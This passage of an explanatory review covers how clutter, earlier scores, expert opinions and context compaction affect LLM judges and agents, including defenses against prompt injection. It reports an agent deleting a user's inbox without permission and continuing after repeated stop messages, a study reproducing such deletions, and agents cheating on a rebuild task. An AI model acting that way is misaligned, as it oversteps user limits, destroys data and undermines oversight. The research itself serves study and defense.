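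The pattern suits only three of the ten applications that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine, and it has limits in those too. One of the three is a chatbot that answers questions about medicines by showing passages from their leaflets. The user sees only text from the leaflets, but the user's request can still influence which passages the model selects, so a warning could be left out.

Another chatbot summarizes a patient's symptoms, obtains a diagnosis from a database or a doctor, and explains it to the patient. If the system deletes the patient's message before the explanation, the model can't use anything the patient wrote that isn't in the summary. But a hostile instruction could survive in the summary. Deleting the summary as well prevents that, but then the explanation can't respond to what the patient said. The system could instead restrict the summary to fixed fields with no free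 text, if the symptoms fit them.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining several patterns, because no single one is likely to be enough. Their case for deleting untrusted text does not depend on whether irrelevant text distracts models, so it gives no reason to delete harmless text.

### Earlier scores

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or checks the work of a model or a person. Its context may include an earlier grade, such as the score of a previous draft. An earlier number can distort people's judgment even if it is arbitrary, because their estimates move toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65.

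Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. They drew that score at random from values below 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

Ratings fell clearly in seven of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average drop, 0.71 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points as a result. GPT-4.1's ratings fell by 0.41 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed.

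It is unclear whether this is anchoring, dilution or something else. The texts were fairly good and the earlier scores were all below the threshold, so a pull toward the earlier score, a pull toward the middle of the scale and a general bias against rejected work would each have lowered the ratings. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average rating fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score, and the size of that score made almost no difference. Anchoring should have produced a larger drop after a score of 1.0 than after 3.9. For a summary, though, GPT-4.1 gave lower ratings after lower scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test an irrelevant number in the same place, so nobody knows which part of the added text caused the drop.

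An earlier label can also prevent a model from correcting a mistake. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a set of 222 commercial messages that an older model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when the prompt contained no earlier label, but 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong one. For 219 other messages, which the older model had classified correctly, adding a false earlier label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

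Warnings did not work consistently. An instruction to disregard earlier evaluations prevented the loss of accuracy on those 219 messages. But when GPT-4.1 rated the summary, its average rating fell by 0.46 points with the warning and by 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore consider omitting irrelevant earlier scores the most direct safeguard where the workflow allows it.

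### A colleague's verdict

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges that can check the work themselves resist other people's opinions. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. They decided whether an agent had completed its task, then decided again after reading a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict.

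The note reversed many right verdicts and also corrected some wrong ones:

| LLM judge | Accuracy without the note | Right verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |

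Deferring to an expert isn't always a mistake. Suppose success and failure are equally likely at first, a judge is right 75% of the time, and an expert is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and the judge sees a success where the expert sees a failure, the odds of success are 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, so the judge should change its verdict. The researchers chose the notes to contradict the judge, but the judge didn't have that information, so the expert's opinion would have looked diagnostic.

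This defense is weaker when the judge has checked the facts. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had correctly copied all 200 customer records into a database, then failed the work because the expert had. If such a check is right 99% of the time, the odds of success are still 11 to 1 after the expert's contrary opinion. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. (A panel of three models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.7 itself, classified the reversals.)

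Brown and colleagues also tested whether the harm came from the expert's claim or simply from extra text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed attempts at tasks and a list of seven or nine types of error, and asked which types were present. They then measured how many more it marked after reading a note:

effect = (types marked with the note − types marked without it) / (types on the list − types marked without it)

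If the judge marks two of seven error types without a note and five with a note, the effect is 3/5, or 60%. The effect was 65% when an expert asserted in the note that the errors were present, and 22% when the expert only flagged them as something to verify. In another set of notes, changing "definitely" to "possibly" reduced the effect from 62% to 22%.

A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of the same length. The large shifts therefore came from the claim, not from the extra words or the mention of an expert. Shortening the context would remove this bias only if it removed the claim.

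Removing the claim also removes any help it would have given, and a warning can reduce that help too. In a separate test, with a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 5% of right verdicts, down from 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%.

Other 2026 studies also found that judges follow such cues. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), even placebo labels influenced judges' verdicts, although one way of organizing the judgment reduced the effect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that five LLM judges from 2026 no longer favored an answer for its position or popularity, but cues of authority still affected them.

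### What forensic examiners learn, and when

Forensic laboratories have a similar problem with human experts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. They changed 17% of their judgments after researchers led them to believe the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. In another experiment, DNA analysts interpreted the same sample differently if they knew one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain.

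A confession is evidence of guilt, but it can do harm if it influences the fingerprint examiner. Suppose the confession has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of guilt and the prints have a ratio of 10. If the two are independent, together they multiply the odds of guilt by 50. An examiner who knows about the confession might present the prints as if they alone had a ratio of 50. A jury that then considers the confession would multiply the odds by 250, because it counts the confession twice.

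The effect extends beyond fingerprints and DNA. *Justice at Risk?* reports that crime scene investigators interpreted a scene differently depending on whether someone had told them it was a suicide or a violent death. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, showing confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in line with what one already believes. That count doesn't measure how often the bias causes errors in real cases.

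These effects mostly differ from dilution, since a confession pushes the examiner toward a particular answer. Some examiners who learned that an earlier match had been a mistake did change their own verdict to the neutral "cannot decide," but the news was a reason to doubt the match, not a useless detail.

Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which examiners receive information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. An expanded version leaves out information that is irrelevant to the examiner's task and orders the rest, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

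The order matters because even necessary information can bias an examiner. Someone who studies a suspect's prints first may then find the same features in a smudged print from the scene. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. Investigators found that this kind of circular reasoning had contributed to the error. According to an account quoted in *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory focused more on a linear approach at least partly in response to that finding.

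The experiments are better evidence of the problem than of this solution, because they varied what examiners knew, not the order in which they learned it. Some examiners also object that they need details of the case. An autopsy, for example, may show that a person drowned but not whether the person fell or was pushed. Sequential unmasking partly meets this objection, because it delays relevant details rather than withholding them. A practical objection is that someone has to sort the information before the examiner sees it, and a small laboratory may not have the staff.

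An LLM judge could work in the same order, recording its own verdict before it receives anyone else's. Neither Kapetanovic and colleagues nor Brown and colleagues tested this. Recording the verdict first would at least show whether a later change came from new evidence or only from someone else's opinion.

### What a court keeps from a jury

Courts keep some evidence from jurors. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, which is close to the definition of diagnostic information. Courts exclude evidence that fails this test. Under Rule 403, a trial judge may also exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as confusing the issues, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweigh its value as proof.

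Because of the word "substantially", a trial judge who is unsure whether a fact would do more harm than good should normally let the jury hear it. A developer who follows the same principle would delete an earlier reviewer's verdict only if it was clearly likely to mislead the model more than help it.

The rule also depends on a trial judge who can examine the disputed evidence without the jury. A system that filters a model's context likewise needs something to examine the text before the model reads it. If the filter is another language model, it has to read the text that the first model is supposed to avoid, and the same text may mislead it.

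### Standing instructions in a long conversation

Irrelevant context could be a safety problem even if its content is harmless. Developers often put rules at the start of the context, such as an instruction never to delete a file without asking. As the conversation grows, the model might follow these rules less reliably.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested this with 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. The user asked ordinary questions and gave rules for the answers, such as avoiding pronouns. Eleven models all became less likely to follow the rules:

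| Rules | Average fall in accuracy from first to last turn | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, from the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

An answer counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force. Part of the 63% therefore comes from models having one rule to follow at the start and three at the end. But models also did worse when the three rules arrived separately than when they arrived together.

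Long conversations did not make models unable to follow instructions. When the user replaced the rule with a new one every ten turns, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. The amount of text after a rule therefore seems to matter more than the total length. Accuracy then often fell faster than it had at the start, so the old text may still have had some effect. (If a conversation became too long for a model, the researchers kept only part of it, so some models may no longer have had the original rule.)

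Whether a rule requires or prohibits something may also matter. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules during a routine software investigation. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of final reports written at turn 5, but in only 33% of those written at turn 16. It included the incident number every time. Two other models showed a similar difference, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule.

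One possible reason is that models copy patterns from their earlier replies. Each reply with an incident number gives the model another example to follow, while a single reply with bullet points gives it an example of breaking the rule. The final task is a detailed report, which also makes bullet points more likely. Gamage expects prohibitions that protect security to weaken in the same way, but did not test any. Models may follow security rules more reliably because developers train them to avoid many harmful actions.

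Models sometimes follow prohibitions more reliably than other rules. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow rules about the form of an answer while also doing a harder task. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, while compliance with rules about the end of the answer fell most. Mittal's and Gamage's results may both be right, because Mittal made the task harder and Gamage made the conversation longer.

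### How much of the harm comes from harmless text

The 50-turn conversations and the software investigations both contained more than useless text, so they don't show what harmless clutter does by itself. Gamage separated the effect of content from that of length in two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools made them break the rules more often, by 12.7 and 7.3 percentage points respectively. Neutral descriptions of at least the same length did less harm. Gamage attributes 62% to 100% of the increase to the content of the cloud descriptions, which would leave at most 38%, or about 5 points, for length.

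Some of the earlier evidence against long contexts is also weaker than it seemed. Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell even when they masked the filler so that the model couldn't use it. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reproduced the fall but disputes that length caused it. Masking leaves a long gap between the positions of the remaining words, which a model never encounters in training. In a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens of filler, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points when the researchers masked the filler and not at all when they left it visible.

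The results on exam questions were similar. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1% correctly with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral filler, and 53.9% with the filler masked. But the same amount of blank space lowered its accuracy to 36.0%, so even meaningless text can do serious harm. These were small models, and the researchers did not test longer visible filler on the exam questions.

Averages can also hide losses on a few questions, which Zhang, Koyejo and Yang measured as worst-tail degradation. Similarly, a model may follow a rule in nearly every conversation but break it in one where the rule matters.

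Harmless text can also raise or lower the rate at which models refuse harmful requests. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 random tokens after the description of a task. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without the extra text and about 40% with the maximum amount. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without the extra text and fewer as the text grew. Its final rate was about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but about half the original rate according to the results section. GPT-5's high refusal rate did not fall.

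Grok 4 Fast refused less often in this test, but it did not become more capable of doing harm because it also became much worse at completing tasks. Its success on harmless tasks fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the extra refusals in other models were unrelated to safety training. In these models, long stretches of random text seem to disrupt behavior in general more than they weaken caution. Ordinary text hurt GPT-4.1-nano's performance less than random text did.

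### Alternatives to deleting clutter

If models break a rule because it is too far back in the context, repeating it may work as well as deleting the text after it. Kutomanov describes a study of conversations about images in which repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised models' compliance rate by 22.3 percentage points on average. In Mittal's experiment, repeating the instruction often brought compliance back to 90–100%.

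A system can also store a user's instructions separately and put them back in a prominent place before each reply. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which the user asked that every reply begin with the letter "r." An ordinary system and one with separate storage both followed the rule at turn 1 and broke it at turn 4, but only the system with separate storage followed it at turn 10. This is a single conversation, and the failure at turn 4 shows that a model can break a rule even when the system keeps it prominent.

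Repetition becomes less useful when there are many rules, because rules also compete with one another. Kutomanov measured this by giving GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, simple rules for replacing one word with another. It could follow about 37 rules and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. With more rules than that, shortening the list of instructions may help more than deleting old messages.

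A developer can enforce the most important rules outside the model's context. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm that must not hit an obstacle. By the time the arm gets close, the context contains tens of thousands of tokens, and the warning about the obstacle is near the beginning. The system therefore stores the obstacle's position outside the context, and separate tools check the planned route before the arm moves. This check works the same way however long the context gets.

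## The case that cutting context trades one error for another

Often nobody can tell useful text from useless text before the model has finished the task, but the argument for cutting context assumes that someone can. Suppose a coding agent opens a settings file, finds nothing wrong and moves on. An hour later, an error message mentions a time limit that is set in that file. A filter that deletes files the agent has stopped using would do no harm in most runs, but here it would delete a file the agent needs again.

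On this view, a filter replaces errors from clutter with errors from missing facts, and a stricter filter removes more of both clutter and needed facts. Kukreja and colleagues found the same trade-off inside models, where their middle-layer repair also removed much of the benefit of helpful text. The objection is strongest for harmless clutter and earlier verdicts, and weaker for hostile instructions, because no task needs them.

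### What an LLM judge needs to see

Some of the most detailed measurements of how missing text affects judgment come from LLM judges. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) kept the judge and the answers the same and varied what else the judge saw. In one example, someone asked what it usually costs to add a story to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

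The main test used answers in which people had already marked the errors. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| What the judge saw | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| The source for a different question | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| The right source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

(The numbers of false complaints are high partly because the researchers ran the judge three times on each answer and counted every complaint.)

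With the wrong source, the judge found more of the marked errors than with no source, but apparently only because it flagged more of the text. Adding 2, 5 or 10 irrelevant documents to the right source lowered the share of marked errors it found by only 2 to 5 percentage points, while leaving the right source out lowered it by nearly 32.

That last figure depends on the scoring method. A small language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. On a larger set of answers, this method gave 65% without the source and 91% with it, while a method based on quoted text gave 95% without the source and 92% with it. Under the second method, a judge can score well by quoting nearly everything, whether or not its complaints are right.

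Another test avoided the problem by using 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported. Three model judges scored 57–59% without the source document and 78–80% with it, where guessing would score 50%. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing document, even though the most expensive one cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

A judge that lacks the relevant text can also make answers worse if another model acts on its complaints. In one experiment, models revised answers that had to meet requirements such as a word limit. The answers met 84% of the requirements at first, but only 70% after revisions based on complaints from a judge that had seen neither the question nor the requirements. Telling the models to revise without any complaints raised the share to 87%, close to the 88% they reached with complaints from a judge that had seen everything.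 When the judge saw the user's question but not the requirements, its complaints still lowered the share by 8 percentage points.

### How much of the source is enough

However, the judge needed only a small part of the source to find most of the errors. Kumar and colleagues also tested it with only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, but made slightly more false complaints. When they removed those sentences and kept everything else, false complaints nearly tripled.

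This filter works well because it runs after the answer exists, so it can search for sentences about a specific claim. A filter that trims an agent's context halfway through a task has to run before anyone knows what the agent will need later.

Even accurate, relevant text can lower a judge's score. When the judge checked news summaries against the original article, it scored 77%, again on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Adding a correct summary written by a person lowered the score to 62%. The judge started to flag accurate sentences, probably because the human summary had left out the facts in them. But when each question had only one right answer, adding that answer raised the judge's score by 5 points. So whether a reference answer helps depends on the task, and a filter would have to take the task into account.

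The researchers found a similar pattern in models that answer questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 45% of the time without supporting text, 81% with a random half of it and 95% with all of it. Adding three irrelevant documents to the full text made little difference, but accuracy was only 20% when the model had irrelevant text alone.

Most of these experiments used a single judge that is no longer among the best models. Kumar and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the threshold. The general result, that a missing source does more harm than extra documents, is more reliable than the exact figures.

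### Which patient details improve a diagnosis

Medicine shows how hard it is to decide in advance which kinds of information to keep. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models on 301 patients whose diagnosis was known from tissue samples. The models first saw basic patient information and the findings from a scan. In another version they also saw the patient's main complaint or medical history, and in a third they saw laboratory results as well. This table averages the share of correct diagnoses over the three models:

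| Organ | Scan findings | Plus complaint or history | Plus laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 67.0% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Lung | 72.5% | 74.6% | 70.7% |
| Breast | 66.4% | 65.4% | 64.8% |

The complaint and the laboratory results each seem to have helped in diagnosing liver disease. For lung disease, the complaint may have helped, but the laboratory results may have hurt. Neither made much difference for breast disease. If these patterns are real, always removing laboratory results would improve lung diagnoses but make liver diagnoses worse.

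The differences between versions may not be real, because none was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and each organ had only about 100 patients. One model's 8-point gain on the liver cases amounts to about eight patients. The study therefore can't show that the extra information is useless either, so it doesn't give developers a sound basis for removing it.

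### What agents lose when they summarize

When a long task nearly fills an agent's context, the software usually has a model summarize the work so far, deletes the original text and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, is probably the most common way of cutting an agent's context, and it can remove an instruction that the user still expects the agent to follow.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment research at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent started deleting her inbox anyway. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. She called this a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026).

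That explanation is Yue's own, and it may be incomplete. Her screenshot shows that the agent kept deleting emails after she sent it several new messages telling it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested the explanation by giving an agent based on gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and instruction. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue," and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the instruction survived. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

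The researchers then added single instructions to other long conversations and had several models and simpler programs shorten them. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. Some of these conversations were many separate chats joined together, so a model might reasonably have assumed that an instruction from an early chat no longer applied. But the researchers also tested real coding tasks, which were not joined together, and no method kept more than 29% of the instructions users had written in them.

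### Why task scores can hide the loss

Stronger models lose less from compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested compaction on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. This result fits neither side of the dispute well, because neither the extra text nor its removal clearly affected the scores.

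Harsher methods sometimes did lower scores. GPT-5.4's score on the research papers fell from 59% to 43% when the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning before the summary, and by the same amount when a smaller model wrote the summary. Neither change clearly hurt Claude Opus 4.6, so a developer who tested only on Claude would have missed the drop in GPT-5.4's score.

Salle and colleagues think compaction does little harm on these tasks because agents save their work in files they can reread. Context is much harder to summarize when a task depends on details throughout it. They cite an earlier study in which a GPT-5 agent using compaction scored 70.5 on a web-search test but only 0.1 on a task that required almost every line of the input.

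Summarizing the context can also drop rules about how to work, because these often exist only in the context. In one task, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, basing their version on it, or using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two. This loss did not cause the cheating the researchers observed, which started before the first summary.

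They found a similar loss in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries kept 81% of users' instructions overall. They lost only 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A summary can therefore describe the task fully but omit the limits the user set on how to do it.

This loss seems fairly easy to prevent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of instructions, which the software added to each summary. The list kept 90–95% of the instructions. On questions that tested whether a model would follow them, accuracy rose from about 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 93–96%.

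### How often a filter can afford to be wrong

An invented example shows how reliable a filter has to be. Suppose a model answers 92% of questions correctly when its context contains only what it needs, and 90% when the context also contains clutter. If a needed fact is missing, it answers only 50% correctly. A filter removes all the clutter, but in a share *d* of cases it also removes a needed fact:

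accuracy with the filter = 92% × (1 − d) + 50% × d = 92% − 42% × d

Without the filter, accuracy is 90%. The filter therefore lowers average accuracy if *d* is more than 2/42, or about 4.8%. A filter that keeps every needed fact in 95% of cases would lower accuracy slightly, to 89.9%.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that every error the model makes when a fact is missing costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, perhaps because the missing fact is an instruction not to delete anything. Without the filter, 100 questions produce 10 ordinary errors, for a cost of 10. With the filter, the cost is:

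8 × (1 − d) + 50 × 10 × d = 8 + 492 × d

The filter is now worthwhile only if *d* is below 2/492, or about 0.4%. If these errors count a hundred times as much, the limit is about one case in 2,500.

Clutter can also cause the severe errors. If the two extra errors it causes per 100 questions are the ones that cost ten times as much, the cost without the filter rises to 28, and the filter is worthwhile even if it drops a needed fact in nearly half of all cases:

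| Errors that cost ten times as much | Highest acceptable share of cases with a dropped fact |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Errors when a needed fact is missing | 0.4% |
| Extra errors from clutter | 48% |
| Both | 4.1% |

A developer who worries about rare disasters therefore can't tell from that worry alone whether cutting context or keeping it is safer. That depends on which is more likely to cause a disaster.

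The harm from irrelevant context is also concentrated in a few questions. In Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's experiment with random letters, 88% of all the change came from the tenth of questions where results improved most and the tenth where they worsened most.

The same calculation works with the measurements from Kumar and colleagues' judge. Removing up to ten irrelevant documents would raise the share of errors it finds by 2 to 5 points, while removing the source would lower it by about 32. A filter would therefore reduce the average share found if it dropped the source in more than about 6% to 16% of cases. Developers rarely know how often their filter drops the source. They could estimate this by rerunning a sample of tasks with the full text, but that would mix the effect of the missing facts with the effect of the clutter.

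### Labeling doubtful text

A system can keep text that may be wrong and tell the model to treat it with caution. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on 61 difficult medical cases. Models listed possible diagnoses from either the case alone or the case plus a doctor's notes. Across 21 model versions, expert notes raised the share of lists that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, while misleading notes lowered it by 5.4 points.

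With these averages, deleting all notes would help overall only if more than 79% of them were misleading, since 20.4 / (20.4 + 5.4) is 0.79. This calculation overstates the value of the notes, because the expert notes always contained the right diagnosis and models could copy it. It also doesn't account for the misleading notes recommending some harmful tests and treatments, which models often repeated.

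The researchers then added a statement to the notes in which the doctor admitted being unsure, told the model the doctor was inexperienced, or did both. Misleading notes had cut the share of GPT-5's lists that included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and all three methods closed that gap. Results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were similar, and expert notes remained as useful as before.

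The labels worked less well against the most dangerous advice. Across the three models, the share of potentially fatal recommendations that a model repeated at least once in 20 attempts fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%. For GPT-5, one of the methods increased that share.

Another safeguard was to run each case 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs. On average across the models, this reduced the share of potentially fatal recommendations that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones. This is the same trade-off as before, except that the filter works on the model's answers instead of its context.

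Labels can reduce the benefit of good advice. When Brown and colleagues warned an LLM judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable, it resisted more of the wrong ones but also benefited less from the right ones. Caution may have worked better with the doctors' notes because a list of possible diagnoses can include both the model's ideas and the doctor's.

### Training models on cluttered text

Developers can also train models to cope with irrelevant text. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a method that adds irrelevant data and competing instructions to training examples without changing the right answer. A model that follows the wrong instruction gets a worse training score.

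The effect of training on such examples depends on the method. Lee and colleagues tried several methods on the small model Qwen3-4B and tested it on prompts with misleading text written for each question. Before training, the model scored 24.6, a kind of average over eleven tests. Training it to imitate example answers lowered the score to 16.7. Rewarding it for right answers instead raised the score to 31.5, and adding a reward for finding the useful text raised the score to 33.4.

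These gains may partly come from better reasoning in general. Training on clutter can also lower scores, as the imitation method did in five of the six comparisons across two models. But training has one clear advantage over filtering, because it removes nothing from the context.

### Answering with and without the text

A system can also have the model answer twice, with and without the extra text, and compare the results. *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) describes such a procedure, in which the model summarizes the information in its memory and in the retrieved documents, then checks whether the two contradict each other.

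When a model answers differently with and without a retrieved text, the difference doesn't show which answer is right. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested an existing method that relies more on the retrieved text the more it changes the model's predictions. When questions that the model could answer correctly from memory came with false text, the method got 70% of them wrong. The same model got only 20% wrong when it read the text in the ordinary way. The text changed the model's predictions by almost the same amount whether the model's own answer was right or wrong.

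Any fixed rule about which answer to trust has a related weakness. If *f* is the share of cases in which the retrieved text is right, the rule's average score is:

average score = f × score with right text + (1 − f) × score with wrong text

Always following the retrieved text works well when *f* is high and badly when it is low. Ignoring the text, which includes deleting all of it, has the opposite result. Pham Van and Tran therefore argue that a system needs an estimate of *f* and evidence about how reliable the model's own knowledge is.

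Their system prompts the model to write down facts from memory before it answers, and repeats this several times to see which facts it states consistently. With these notes, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly answered 67% of the questions that it could answer from memory but that came with false text, compared with 8% without them. The system did best when it used the true value of *f*, which a real developer would have to estimate. It did not improve results on questions where the model had no knowledge of its own.

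Much of an agent's context is of that last kind. A model can't know from memory what is in a company's files or what a user has forbidden, so it can't decide whether to trust the text by comparing its answers with and without it. The comparison could still be useful as a warning. If an agent would delete a set of emails only when an old message is removed from its context, the software has a good reason to keep the message and ask the user before deleting them.
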